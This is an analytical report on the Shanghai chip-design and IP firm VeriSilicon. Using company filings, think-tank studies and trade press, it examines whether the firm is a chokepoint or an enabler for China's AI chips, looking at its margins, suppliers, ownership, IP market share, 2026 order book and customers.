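# VeriSilicon in analyses of China's AI chip supply: chokepoint or enabler?

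## What VeriSilicon sells and where it sits in the making of an AI chip

VeriSilicon Microelectronics is a Shanghai company that licenses ready-made pieces of chip design and designs whole chips for other firms. It owns no factory and sells no chips under its own name. Its customers include chip companies, carmakers, internet firms and cloud providers, and more and more of its work goes into chips for artificial intelligence. On its *Investor Relations* page, VeriSilicon now advertises a "long-standing focus on AI ASIC custom silicon". A custom AI chip, or ASIC, is designed for one customer's AI workload, unlike a general-purpose graphics processor (GPU). The focus looks more recent than "long-standing" suggests. In its April 2026 application to list shares in Hong Kong, VeriSilicon reported that chips for the Internet of Things brought in 41% of its revenue in 2023, while data processing,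 which includes data-centre chips, brought in 13.5%. By 2025 data processing had reached 34% and become the largest category.

AI policy researchers study firms like VeriSilicon because of compute governance, the use of the supply of computing power, especially advanced chips, to regulate AI. Somebody has to design a chip before a factory can make it, so compute governance may also extend to chip design. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Reinsch and Junusova call design services, design software and core chip IP "critical tools for developing semiconductors". They argue that these tools have become more important to China's semiconductor strategy as US and allied export controls have expanded. VeriSilicon sells design services and chip IP, and buys design software.

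A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control, that buyers cannot soon replace, and whose supply a government can cut off. An enabler is a supplier that lets other firms build chips they could not build as fast, as cheaply or at all without it. A supplier can help many firms without being a chokepoint. For example, a design house with ten equally good rivals could be useful to dozens of customers, but losing it would delay them by little more than the time needed to hire another. VeriSilicon calls its business model a "foundational enabler", but this is marketing language unless there is evidence of what its customers would have done otherwise.

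VeriSilicon and many of its customers are in China, and a foreign government cannot easily stop one Chinese firm from working for another. It can more easily restrict what VeriSilicon buys from abroad, so it matters what the company makes itself and what it buys at each step.

### One chip, from specification to delivery

A Chinese cloud company that wants a chip to run its own language models starts by setting requirements for what the chip must do, how fast, and at what power, size and cost. VeriSilicon's engineers turn these into a specification with performance targets and a list of the circuit blocks the chip will need. This is the first step of design services, in which an outside firm turns a customer's specification into a layout a factory can make. VeriSilicon takes on all or part of that work. It tells customers they can keep product definition and core architecture and hand over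 the rest.

The architecture determines which computing units the chip has, how much memory it has, and how data moves between them. Data movement increasingly limits AI chips, according to CIC, the consultancy VeriSilicon hired to write the industry chapter of its application. VeriSilicon's platform for generative-AI chips combines general-purpose parallel processors with neural processing units (NPUs), circuit blocks specialised in running neural networks. It also supports high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most data-centre AI chips need. The engineers compare candidate architectures using in-house performance models, measurements from earlier chips, and electronic design automation (EDA) software. VeriSilicon buys this software, which engineers use to design and check chips, from outside suppliers.

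Chip IP, also called core IP or semiconductor IP, is a pre-designed, tested block of circuitry that a chip designer licenses instead of designing it. VeriSilicon offers six families of its own processor blocks (graphics, neural network, video, signal processing, image processing and display) and more than 1,700 analogue, radio and interface blocks. Its range includes no family of CPU cores, the general-purpose processors that run an operating system and coordinate the other blocks. VeriSilicon's platform for high-performance chips uses several CPU cores, which have to come from another licensor or from an open design.

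VeriSilicon also pays for other kinds of outside IP. Its fourth-largest supplier in 2023, with 10% of purchases, was a UK-listed, Canada-based specialist in high-speed interface blocks. The application doesn't name the supplier, but the description fits Alphawave, which made VeriSilicon its exclusive sales partner for mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau in 2021. In 2024, a US-listed vendor of EDA tools and IP accounted for 11% of purchases. Only about half of VeriSilicon's custom-chip customers use VeriSilicon's own IP in their projects, so the company can work on a chip that contains none of its IP.

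Once the blocks are chosen, the engineers write the remaining logic as code and join everything together. They test the design in simulation, on reprogrammable chips and on emulators, and VeriSilicon says its set-up can handle more than a billion logic gates. In the next step, physical implementation, VeriSilicon's own staff use bought software to turn the logic into a layout, a geometric plan of where every component and wire goes. Meanwhile, another team writes the drivers and developer kits that programmers need to use the chip.

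After an internal review, the layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry produces the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and a small trial batch. Packaging and testing firms finish the samples, which VeriSilicon and the customer then check against the specification. VeriSilicon reports successful trial production on processes from 14 down to 4 nanometres. Smaller numbers generally mean denser and more advanced chips. About 24% of the 104 design projects it had under way at the end of 2025 were at 7 nanometres or below.

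If the samples pass, the customer can order in volume through VeriSilicon's mass-production service. On the customer's behalf, VeriSilicon orders wafers from outside factories, monitors quality and yield, and arranges a first test to avoid the cost of packaging faulty chips. It then manages packaging, final testing and delivery. Its foundry partners include TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea, SMIC of mainland China and GlobalFoundries of the United States.

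VeriSilicon depends on other companies for all the physical work. Four wafer suppliers accounted for 61% of its total purchases in 2025. The largest, with 28.5%, was a Chinese distributor for a South Korean manufacturer. A US-headquartered foundry took 16.8%, a Taiwanese one 9.2% and a mainland Chinese one 6.9%. If the distributor was reselling the Korean firm's wafers, as seems likely, nearly nine-tenths of VeriSilicon's spending with these four suppliers was on wafers from foreign and Taiwanese manufacturers. VeriSilicon is also exposed through packaging. It attributes recent swings in its production margins to soaring memory prices and a shortage of substrates, the boards on which packagers mount a chip.

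### How it earns its money

VeriSilicon groups its income into IP, design and mass production. The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked about that income, and VeriSilicon's *Reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Inquiry Letter on the 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in July, gives the corresponding margins.

| Source of income | What the customer pays for | 2025 revenue, RMB million | Share of revenue | Gross margin |
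|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP licences | The right to use a block in a design | 671 | 21.3% | About 87%, licences and royalties together (calculated) |
| IP royalties | A fee per unit sold, or a percentage of sales | 111 | 3.5% | As above |
| Design fees | Engineering, from specification to approved samples | 877 | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| Mass-production service | Finished wafers or chips | 1,490 | 47.3% | 18.1% |

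VeriSilicon's gross profit in 2025 was RMB 1,078 million. Design and mass production together contributed about 395 million, which leaves about 683 million from IP on revenue of 782 million, a gross margin of about 87%. So most of VeriSilicon's revenue comes from designing chips and getting them made, but more than 60% of its gross profit comes from IP. That share overstates how profitable IP is, because gross profit excludes the cost of developing the IP blocks, which is counted as research and development. VeriSilicon spent RMB 1,313 million on research and development in 2025, more than its gross profit, and made a net loss that year.

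The exchange mainly questioned whether VeriSilicon's mass-production business, where materials make up 98% of costs, did anything beyond passing on other companies' wafers. VeriSilicon answered that it chooses the suppliers, is responsible for quality and delivery, and bears the risk of collecting payment. It negotiates a markup on what the factories charge, and the customer does not see the underlying cost. The auditor accepted its treatment of the full sale price as revenue.

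In the reply, VeriSilicon says all its mass-production revenue in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 came from its own design projects, and that no customer brought it a chip designed elsewhere to have it made. If so, it was not acting as a purchasing agent for designers who could not or would rather not approach a foundry themselves. It may have done only part of the work on some of those designs, though, since it takes on "all or part" of the design process.

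VeriSilicon also says it does not tie itself to one foundry. It argues that no single factory suits every customer, so it keeps long-term relations with many and picks one for each project according to process, cost and delivery time. It says no customer dictates the choice. However, it told the exchange that rivals that work with a fixed foundry, through pooled purchasing or shareholdings, usually get discounts. VeriSilicon's combined margin on design and production was 16.7% in 2025, against an average of 26% for three Taiwanese competitors. Discounts explain only part of the gap. VeriSilicon also points out that the Taiwanese figures include high-margin IP, and that it priced some strategic projects low to gain experience.

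In return, the company claims more flexibility when production comes under strain. That is plausible for ordinary shortages, but it depends on how many factories offer the process a chip needs and are willing to take the order, and few meet both conditions for the most advanced AI chips.

### American roots, scattered owners

Wayne Wei-Ming Dai, a former professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, set up VeriSilicon in August 2001 through Celestry Design Technologies, an EDA company that Cadence bought in 2002. VeriSilicon opened a sales office and research centre in San Jose in 2003, a research centre in Dallas in 2006 and a sales office in Austin in 2021. Nearly all of its roughly 2,000 employees work in China, but it still runs the research centres in Silicon Valley and Dallas.

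Some of VeriSilicon's core technology originated in the United States. Its signal-processing blocks derive from a unit it bought from LSI Logic in 2006, and its graphics blocks from Vivante, an IP firm in Santa Clara, California. EE Times' *VeriSilicon to Acquire Vivante* (2015) reported on 12 October 2015 that the two private companies had agreed to an all-stock deal on undisclosed terms. VeriSilicon (2016) announced the deal's completion on 6 January 2016. Vivante remains a wholly owned US subsidiary that licenses IP and does research, which gives US rules a way to reach VeriSilicon that they would not have with a purely Chinese design house.

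No shareholder comes close to a majority. As of March 2026, VeriSilicon listed three holders above 5%:

- VeriSilicon Limited, an offshore company that holds staff shares, had 11.39%. Wayne Dai and two siblings own about 65% of it between them.
- Wealth Strategy, a Hong Kong company belonging to the investor Kung Hung Ka, had 6.55%.
- China's national chip investment fund had 5.40%. The Ministry of Finance owns about 36% of the fund.

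The fund exists to carry out state policy. Its aims, according to VeriSilicon's *Major Investors* page, are "major breakthroughs" in the chip industry and national information security. The fund has been selling its shares. It held 34.7 million, or 7.11%, in an older shareholder list from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and 28.4 million by March 2026. A stake of that size may well give the fund influence, but it does not by itself make VeriSilicon a state company.

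VeriSilicon's place in Chinese industrial policy is clearer in its work on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes, which any company may use and modify. VeriSilicon led the founding of the China RISC-V Industry Consortium in 2018 and of a Shanghai centre for open processors in 2024. In August 2023 the trade paper DigiTimes called it "a major player in China's RISC-V ecosystem". By the end of 2025, 42 customers had used its design services for RISC-V chips. RISC-V is also a possible source of the CPU cores VeriSilicon lacks. In August 2025 it agreed in principle to buy Xinlai Zhirong, a Shanghai RISC-V firm, but the sellers pulled out and the deal was off by December.

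### How it differs from Arm, Broadcom and Cambricon

Arm, the British firm behind the processor designs in most smartphones, has earned most of its revenue from licensing IP. VeriSilicon also licenses IP, on a far smaller scale, but three-quarters of its revenue comes from designing chips and getting them made. A customer that hires VeriSilicon for the full service needs far fewer chip engineers of its own than one that licenses an Arm core and does everything else itself.

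Broadcom is the closer model. CIC names Broadcom and Marvell as the American firms that have grown by building custom AI chips for companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, and expects Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance to create similar demand in China. CIC's ranking disguises company names, but the leader is almost certainly Broadcom, since it is described as a US company founded in 1961 that sells chips and infrastructure software. CIC puts the leader's 2025 revenue from custom chips at $12.8 billion, compared with $0.33 billion for VeriSilicon. Broadcom also sells its own standard chips, whereas VeriSilicon advertises that it does not compete with its customers.

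Companies such as Cambricon, a Beijing firm, design AI chips, sell them under their own names and have to find buyers for the finished product. VeriSilicon generally starts production only after a customer has ordered, and the chip carries the customer's brand.

VeriSilicon is now less clearly distinct from companies that sell their own AI chips. Since June 2024 it has been developing, at its own expense, a general-purpose data-centre processor for training and running large models, along with a software stack. It received the second batch of samples from the factory in May 2026 and expected to finish development in the second half of the year. It plans to earn money from the design through its custom-chip service and already has an order. A customer that used the design largely unchanged would get something close to what Cambricon sells, under the customer's own brand.

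## Is chip IP a chokepoint, and does VeriSilicon remove it?

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, January 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls chip IP and design software "key chokepoints for China". *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context* (Lee and Kleinhans, June 2021), written for the German think tanks Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and MERICS, also calls design software a chokepoint, but says only that a government can use chip IP as one against countries that depend on foreign suppliers.

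Either way, the argument needs four claims to hold:

- Foreign firms dominate the supply of chip IP.
- Chinese chip designers depend on that supply.
- They cannot soon replace it.
- A government can cut it off.

VeriSilicon is the hard case for the argument that chip IP is a chokepoint. Lee and Kleinhans noted that observers often identify it as China's only significant IP provider. It weakens the argument for some kinds of IP block, mostly those used in phones, cameras and other devices, but much less for CPU cores and the fastest interfaces.

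### Foreign firms dominate the supply

Khan and colleagues valued the IP market at $3.9 billion in 2019. American firms had 52% of it and European firms, chiefly Britain's Arm, had 43%. Chinese firms, whose capabilities the report rated as "low", had about 2%. Khan and colleagues list VeriSilicon among the leading suppliers but don't mention it again when they discuss chip IP. They describe chokepoints as items for advanced chips "exclusively produced by the United States and its allies". Since their list includes VeriSilicon, chip IP as a whole doesn't meet that description, although particular kinds of IP still might.

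The market has since become more concentrated. *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high* (Esteve, 2025) reports that the four largest suppliers took 75% of revenue in 2024, up from 72% in 2023. Arm had 44% and Synopsys, an American firm that also sells EDA tools, had 23%. Total revenue rose 20% to $8.5 billion in 2024. Esteve works for IPnest, the research firm whose rankings most of the industry quotes.

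CIC (2026) gives a newer ranking in *行業概覽* ("Industry Overview"), its chapter of the Hong Kong application. CIC put the 2025 market at $9.5 billion and VeriSilicon in joint eighth place with 1.2%. No other mainland Chinese company made the top ten. VeriSilicon paid CIC RMB 500,000 for the research, so the ranking probably doesn't understate its position. CIC also ranks VeriSilicon joint second in the world among suppliers that focus on digital IP, but the leader, whose description fits Arm, had nearly forty times VeriSilicon's revenue.

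Reinsch and Junusova, writing in October 2025, drew on older figures that make the company look more like a rising challenger. They ranked it seventh in the world in 2022, with IP revenue up 22% in a year. Set beside CIC's figures for 2025, the trend reverses:

| Year | VeriSilicon's IP revenue | World IP market | VeriSilicon's share (calculated) | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $109 million | $5.6 billion | 1.9% | – |
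| 2022 | $133.6 million | $6.6 billion | 2.0% | 7th |
| 2025 | About $110 million | $9.5 billion | 1.2% | Joint 8th |

The market grew by more than 40% in three years, while VeriSilicon's IP revenue returned to roughly its 2021 level. A weaker yuan cannot fully explain this, because the revenue barely moved in yuan either, from RMB 765 million in 2023 to RMB 782 million in 2025. The company's recent growth has come from custom chips. It ranks higher on licence fees alone, which reflect new business better than royalties do. CIC places it sixth on that measure, with a 1.7% share. IPnest gave it the same ranks for 2023, eighth in total IP revenue and sixth in licence fees, according to VeriSilicon's *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025), the summary of its annual report.

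Reinsch and Junusova's CSIS paper puts VeriSilicon's share of the world market for IP licences at 3% in 2022, and its share of the "global semiconductor design market" at 3% in 2023. The licence figure is plausible, because CIC puts licence fees at about $3.9 billion in 2022, and 3% of that is $117 million, which is consistent with VeriSilicon's $133.6 million from licences and royalties together. But the design figure cannot be right. Khan and colleagues valued chip design at $143 billion in 2019, and 3% of that would be over $4 billion, roughly ten times VeriSilicon's total revenue in 2025.

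### Chinese designers depend on it

Khan and colleagues reported that 95% of Chinese chips contained IP licensed from Arm, which is the most striking evidence of dependence. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary and at the time China's leading designer, also relied on Arm. The 95% figure includes every chip with any Arm block in it, from washing-machine controllers to server processors, so it overstates how much of China's AI hardware depends on Arm. It also predates most of the current generation of Chinese AI chips.

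Still, VeriSilicon cannot relieve the dependence on Arm. Arm owns an instruction set, the commands that a processor understands. Lee and Kleinhans point out that software written for one instruction set has to be adapted before it runs on another. A rival core that is just as fast can still fail if programmers don't support it. VeriSilicon has no CPU family of its own, so a Chinese designer who lost Arm would have to look elsewhere for the core.

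RISC-V is the most likely substitute for proprietary British and American cores. Khan and colleagues thought that building on open instruction sets could take Chinese designers years, but would end their reliance on those cores if it worked. VeriSilicon is well placed to help with everything around the core. By the end of 2025, RISC-V chip companies had used its IP in 14 chips, and 25 of its own RISC-V design projects had gone into production, according to the *業務* ("Business") chapter of its Hong Kong application (VeriSilicon, 2026). When its bid for a core supplier collapsed in December 2025, the company said its RISC-V plans had not changed, according to the trade site Design & Reuse.

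VeriSilicon also depends on foreign IP. In 2024 it took a licence from Arteris, an American firm that specialises in interconnect IP, the circuitry that carries data between the blocks of a chip. This weakens the case for counting VeriSilicon as a domestic replacement, because a Chinese customer could hire a Chinese design house, use Chinese processor blocks and still end up with an American interconnect joining them. The licence shows that VeriSilicon preferred to buy an interconnect, not that it was unable to build one. VeriSilicon has also bought foreign interface IP, and in the business chapter it describes building its design platforms from its own IP "or" that of third parties.

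### They cannot soon replace it

Lee and Kleinhans described the barriers to entering the IP business as relatively low, because a newcomer needs skilled engineers and research money but no factory. Yet they also thought it "nearly impossible" for Chinese suppliers to offer internationally competitive IP in all or most categories within ten years.

A good team can develop and sell one block, but a modern chip needs memory interfaces, AI accelerators, power management, security and wireless links, each of which takes different specialists. The supplier then has to work with each foundry to make sure the block works on that foundry's process. Lee and Kleinhans thought Chinese IP firms had grown through people who learned the trade abroad and came home, as VeriSilicon's founder did. They expected that route to narrow as the US and Chinese industries separated, but also to matter less as China's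 industry matured. Chinese industry commentators at the time conceded that domestic firms, apart from VeriSilicon and possibly Arm's Chinese affiliate, were "lagging far behind".

The forecast's ten years run to mid-2031, and a little over half of them have passed. On revenue, the forecast looks sound. CIC credits VeriSilicon with IP in more categories than any other supplier, yet those categories together give it only 1.2% of the world market, so offering a type of IP doesn't mean designers will choose it over the alternatives. Lee and Kleinhans also expected, without giving a date, that there would "almost certainly" be more internationally competitive Chinese suppliers like VeriSilicon. None had reached the top ten by 2025.

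But revenue rankings leave out IP that earns no licence fees, such as free RISC-V cores and the blocks that Huawei and Alibaba design for their own chips. In 2020, Alibaba released what it called the world's most powerful RISC-V processor. Export controls give Chinese firms a further reason to replace American technology, which is the CSIS paper's main concern. China could therefore need much less foreign IP without any Chinese supplier rising in the rankings, and it is hard to tell from sales figures how far this has gone.

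How soon a Chinese designer could replace a foreign block also depends a great deal on which block it is.

VeriSilicon is strongest in NPUs. It reports that by the end of 2025, 91 customers had put its NPU blocks into more than 140 chip designs and shipped nearly 200 million chips. Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risk, cites an earlier company claim of more than 100 million. VeriSilicon's *2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案* (2026), an action plan for shareholders, lists uses in servers, cars, tablets, phones, smart-home devices and wearables. The company doesn't split the shipments by use, but the average of about 1.4 million chips per design suggests mostly consumer devices.

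These sales show that Chinese camera and phone companies have a domestic source of NPU blocks. But NPU blocks were probably never much of a chokepoint. Reinsch and Junusova list six British, American and Chinese firms whose broad IP portfolios include AI accelerators, and NPUs have no equivalent of the software that has accumulated around Arm over decades. VeriSilicon has done best in a part of the market where customers had other options.

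There is less evidence of VeriSilicon's role in data-centre processors. The company has designed a general-purpose parallel processor for heavy computing and says it has licensed the design to several developers of high-performance chips, but it does not name them or say how many chips they have shipped. Its video processors are better established, with seven of the world's twenty largest cloud providers and three of China's five largest internet companies using them. Cloud providers need these processors to convert video for millions of viewers, but do not use them to train language models. A company that orders its own AI chip often wants to design the main computing core itself, because it hopes to outperform a standard GPU there, and would rather license the other parts.

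Much of that "everything else" is interface IP. An AI chip has to exchange data with memory, with other chips in the same package and with thousands of other processors in the building. Esteve lists the blocks that high-performance computing calls for:

- PCIe and CXL, standards for connecting a processor to the devices around it
- Ethernet and SerDes, the latter being circuits that push data at very high speed through a few wires
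- UCIe, a standard for links between small chips in one package
- controllers for external memory, including HBM

Revenue from wired interfaces grew by 23.5% in 2024, slightly faster than revenue from processors. Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave led the category.

The interface IP that VeriSilicon highlights includes a UCIe interface for a 4-nanometre process, PCIe and high-speed SerDes, and the company says customers have taken most of its interface blocks into mass production. It does not highlight HBM interface IP, though its generative-AI platform supports HBM. It is less clear whether its blocks match the market leaders' at the speeds data centres need, and its sales give little reason to think they do. CIC observes that the large EDA vendors develop interface IP in close integration with foundry processes, so a rival has to catch up on both circuit design and foundry relationships.

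Alphawave started in 2017 and had more than $270 million in revenue seven years later, over twice what VeriSilicon earned from all its IP. Lee and Kleinhans were therefore right that a newcomer can break into the IP business, although Alphawave wasn't Chinese.

Chiplets could make IP easier to replace. A chiplet is a small chip that designers combine with others in one package, so a supplier can sell a block as finished silicon instead of a design file. Reinsch and Junusova place VeriSilicon "at the forefront" of chiplet technologies and standards. They also report that Beijing sees chiplets as affordable IP with little exposure to foreign suppliers, and that combining small chips into powerful units can help Chinese companies get around export controls. Their specifics about VeriSilicon, such as AI processor blocks with 60 customers and a new series of graphics IP, concern processors and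 do not show that its chiplets have sold. Splitting a chip into chiplets also adds connections between them, which increases demand for the kind of interface IP in which Chinese suppliers are weakest.

### A government can cut it off

Lee and Kleinhans asked of each step in chipmaking whether a country with a dominant position could use it against others. They did not consider chip design a key chokepoint, because design skill exists in many countries and rests on things that are hard to stop at a border. When American controls hit HiSilicon, its revenue collapsed and skilled staff left, but other Chinese firms appeared to gain the most. They did consider EDA software a key chokepoint. Three vendors held 90% of the Chinese market in late 2020, and designers of advanced chips need constant updates from them, so even a pirated copy soon loses its value.

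Chip IP falls somewhere between the two. Lee and Kleinhans argued that controls could work where a few firms dominate a special type of IP. They did not say how quickly such controls would have an effect, which probably varies. Once a supplier has delivered a block, the customer has the files and is technically able to keep making the same chip. Designing the next chip would be harder. A high-speed interface that works on one foundry's 7-nanometre process can't be moved to another process unchanged, and without the supplier's help the customer would have to redo much of the work. An old Arm CPU core would still run Arm software, but it would fall further behind newer cores each year.

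It also matters which government cuts off the IP. In CIC's top ten for 2025, companies headquartered in the US had about 32% of world IP revenue and those headquartered in Britain about 47%, nearly all of it Arm's. To restrict the British share, the US therefore needs either Britain's cooperation or a legal basis in the product itself, such as American technology it contains. In 2021 Arm concluded that its latest instruction set fell outside US export controls, and Lee and Kleinhans took this to mean that Chinese companies could keep using it. RISC-V is even harder for the US to restrict because the foundation that maintains the standard is headquartered in Switzerland.

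China also has some leverage. At the time of the CSET study, Arm's Chinese affiliate, 51% owned by Chinese investors, brought in 27% of Arm's worldwide licensing revenue. If Britain cut China off, it would seriously damage one of its own most important technology companies. Chinese regulators can also hold up mergers. In 2021 Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, which Khan and colleagues estimated would have put more than 90% of the IP market under American firms. Lee and Kleinhans reported that many observers expected Beijing to effectively block the deal. It never went through, and Arm now trades on Nasdaq as a separate company headquartered in Britain.

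Smaller takeovers have put chip IP companies under both Chinese and American ownership. A Chinese state-owned fund bought Imagination, a British designer of graphics IP, in 2017. In December 2025, Design & Reuse reported that Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, had completed its purchase of Alphawave, whose interface IP VeriSilicon had agreed to sell in China.

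## Does VeriSilicon's design work enable Chinese AI chips?

A company that can license every IP block it needs still has to turn those blocks into a working chip. The case for VeriSilicon as an enabler is that it designs chips and arranges their production, so internet and cloud companies without full chip teams can get their own AI chips. VeriSilicon calls this approach "design-lite".

It is hard to show that VeriSilicon's design work enables Chinese AI chips. The company's accounts can confirm that customers pay for its services, but not what those customers would have done without them. Finding that out requires evidence about particular customers, and VeriSilicon publishes little of it.

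### What the order book measures

VeriSilicon's results for the first half of 2026 appear to support the claim that its design work enables Chinese AI chips. Revenue rose 91% to RMB 1,864 million. Orders in hand reached RMB 12,449 million at the end of June, and AI computing accounted for about 90% of the year's new orders, according to TechNode's *VeriSilicon reports 91% first-half revenue growth as AI orders reach 90%* (2026). Li (2026), in *VeriSilicon revenue surges 91% as AI ASIC backlog swells to US$1.85B*, converts the revenue to $276 million.

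Design work brought in a small part of this. 周 (2026), in *在手订单金额124亿，芯原股份为何难掩亏损？* ("With RMB 12.4 billion of orders in hand, why can't VeriSilicon hide its losses?"), reported that mass production earned RMB 1,163 million and all design work RMB 350 million. Only RMB 144 million of the design revenue (about $21 million, or less than 8% of total revenue) came from AI computing.

VeriSilicon's third-quarter report, published on 30 October, confirms the half-year revenue breakdown, because subtracting the third-quarter figures from the nine-month totals gives the same numbers. The report also changes the assessment somewhat.

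| RMB million | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1,864 | 1,317 |
| Mass production | 1,163 | 736 |
| Design | 350 | 357 |
| Design for AI computing | 144 | About 215 (calculated) |
| IP licences and royalties | 349 | 224 |
| Net loss | 612 | 257 |
| Orders in hand at end of period | 12,449 | 18,569 |

VeriSilicon's total revenue in the third quarter was less than 3% higher than a year earlier. The 91% growth in the first half was due in large part to a weak first half of 2025, when the company earned less than it did in the third quarter of that year alone.

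VeriSilicon earned more from AI design work in the third quarter than in the whole first half, which is the best sign in its accounts that it is designing more AI chips, not just delivering more of them. But its total design revenue was about 17% lower than in the third quarter of 2025 (calculated from the company's growth rates), so AI work may partly have replaced other work.

VeriSilicon's orders have grown far faster than its number of design projects. Orders in hand at the end of September were 3.7 times their level at the end of 2025, while design projects under way rose from 104 to 110. Projects at 7 nanometres or below, the class that includes most advanced AI chips, rose from about 25 to 29.

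The gap arises because more than RMB 15 billion of the orders in hand are for mass production. If materials again make up 98% of costs and the gross margin stays at 18%, as in 2025, about RMB 12 billion of that will pay for wafers and other materials. The order book therefore mostly measures how many chips customers want VeriSilicon to buy from factories, and is a poor guide to how many the company can design.

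Design work can be important even when it brings in much less revenue than production, because a customer pays for a design once but pays for every chip made from it. VeriSilicon says that all 119 chips that earned production revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from its own design projects. Another 65 designs were waiting to enter production. On that evidence, customers get working chips from VeriSilicon's engineers and then order them in volume, which supports the claim that the company is an enabler.

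The orders also have to become chips. Design orders usually take 9 to 12 months to turn into revenue and production orders 6 to 18 months, according to 财闻's *芯原股份：AI算力相关新签订单占比90% 预计2026年下半年实现经调整后EBITDA转正* (2026), a summary of VeriSilicon's August meetings with investors. Delivering RMB 15 billion of production within 18 months would mean averaging RMB 2.5 billion a quarter, more than three times what VeriSilicon delivered in the third quarter. The company says the timing depends on its customers' shipment plans and the foundries' free capacity.

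Some forecasters seem to have ignored this. 中财网's *芯原股份AI订单暴增254% 量产放量收入高增* (2026) cites a broker's August forecast of RMB 6.28 billion in 2026 revenue. To reach that, VeriSilicon would need about RMB 3.1 billion in the fourth quarter, more than double its best quarter so far.

Investors have become less enthusiastic. By 19 August the share price had halved from its late June peak, to RMB 185, according to 雷达财经's *芯原股份半年亏6亿，市值一个多月蒸发近千亿* (2026). By 5 November it had fallen to RMB 113, according to 东方财富网's *机构调研，芯原股份称在手订单达185.69亿元，预计2027年经调整归母净利润转正* (2026).

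VeriSilicon lost RMB 869 million in the first nine months, well over its loss for all of 2025, and spent RMB 1,407 million on research and development. In effect, its shareholders are covering part of the cost of its customers' chips. The company can probably keep this up for a while because customers usually pay part of a production order in advance, and operations brought in RMB 1,127 million in cash over the same nine months. VeriSilicon expects a profit in 2027, excluding share-based pay and some acquisition costs.

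### Who places the orders

A handful of customers probably account for most of the new business. Design & Reuse's *Surge in custom chip business propels VeriSilicon's Q1 revenue to double* (2026) put the year's new orders at RMB 8.24 billion by 29 April. But orders in hand rose only from about RMB 5.08 billion to RMB 5.13 billion in the first quarter. Adding the quarter's revenue to that increase gives about RMB 0.9 billion of new orders by the end of March, which leaves roughly RMB 7.3 billion for April.

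By the same arithmetic, VeriSilicon signed another RMB 5.9 billion between the start of July and 17 August. These two bursts make up more than three-quarters of the RMB 17.2 billion it had signed by 30 October. The calculation ignores cancellations and exchange rates, but neither could plausibly produce jumps this large. A steady stream of medium-sized customers wouldn't produce them either.

The AI share of new orders has since fallen from 91% in April and 90% in August to just over 83% at the end of October. Unless VeriSilicon changed how it classifies orders, only about a third of the business it signed after mid-August was for AI computing.

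VeriSilicon's production revenue was already concentrated in 2025. According to the company's July reply to the Shanghai exchange, its largest production customer paid RMB 480 million and its second largest paid RMB 416 million, together about 60% of production revenue. The top five accounted for 79%. The reply identifies these customers only by rank.

The enabler claim is about internet and cloud companies, which may be a minority of VeriSilicon's business. In the first nine months of 2026, device makers, large internet companies, cloud providers and carmakers brought in RMB 899 million, or 28% of revenue. That share could rise as the new orders turn into revenue. Most of the rest presumably came from chip companies, which already have design teams and hire VeriSilicon to extend them, a weaker kind of enabling. About 28% of revenue came from outside mainland China, so some of the chips are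 not Chinese.

Chinese-language media are more specific about customers than the accounts. The Hong Kong financial site Finet reports that VeriSilicon provides custom AI chips and IP licences to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. VeriSilicon names all six, along with Samsung, as long-term collaborators, but doesn't say which of them ordered a whole AI chip. Its best-documented project with Google is a small NPU for glasses, wearables and toys. VeriSilicon's August progress report for shareholders says it has served seven of the world's ten largest cloud providers with custom chips and IP, but that count might well include a provider that had licensed only a single video block.

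Unconfirmed rumours also circulated in 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had placed AI chip orders with VeriSilicon. ByteDance isn't among the customers VeriSilicon names, although that list is incomplete. The bursts of orders in 2026 would fit a customer of ByteDance's size, but they would also fit Alibaba, Tencent, or a chip company with a large contract of its own.

In July 2025, Kharon warned investors in the EDA vendors Synopsys and Cadence about the vendors' partners in China, and singled out VeriSilicon as one with "notable risk exposure". VeriSilicon's 2020 prospectus listed customers including Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the surveillance-camera maker Dahua. The US had put Huawei and Dahua on the Entity List in 2019, so anyone sending them controlled American items needs a licence. ZTE had been on the list earlier. Kharon added that VeriSilicon had offered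 "limited visibility" into its customers since 2020.

The prospectus is good evidence that VeriSilicon had done business with all three companies by 2020, but it does not establish what they bought. A company would be on the list whether it had licensed one circuit block for a camera or ordered a data-centre processor. Huawei had HiSilicon to design its chips, so it is unlikely to have bought a complete design service. The list also does not show who is a customer now, and it predates the generative AI boom that produced the current orders.

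VeriSilicon's later reticence about its customers is hard to interpret. It might be hiding customers that would worry its American suppliers, or it might be keeping commercial secrets, as design houses often do. The customers it has named since Kharon wrote don't include Huawei, ZTE or Dahua, but it hasn't disclosed their order sizes. Kharon's finding is a reason to check whom VeriSilicon works for, but it is weak evidence that VeriSilicon has helped anyone build an AI chip.

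### Where design is not the limit

The strongest evidence against the importance of outside design is that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, designs its own. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei is trying to own every stage of production, from design and factories to memory and packaging. They estimated that it would ship 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025.

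They argued that Huawei's bottleneck was HBM. By their count, China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of it from Samsung before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024, and would soon run out. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If HBM were plentiful, they thought, Chinese factories could make the other parts for more than 5 million of them.

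These forecasts date from September 2025 and assumed no smuggling, but the gap between 300,000 and 5 million is so wide that the argument would hold even if the forecasts contained large errors. If Patel and colleagues were even roughly right, better design services would have barely increased Huawei's output.

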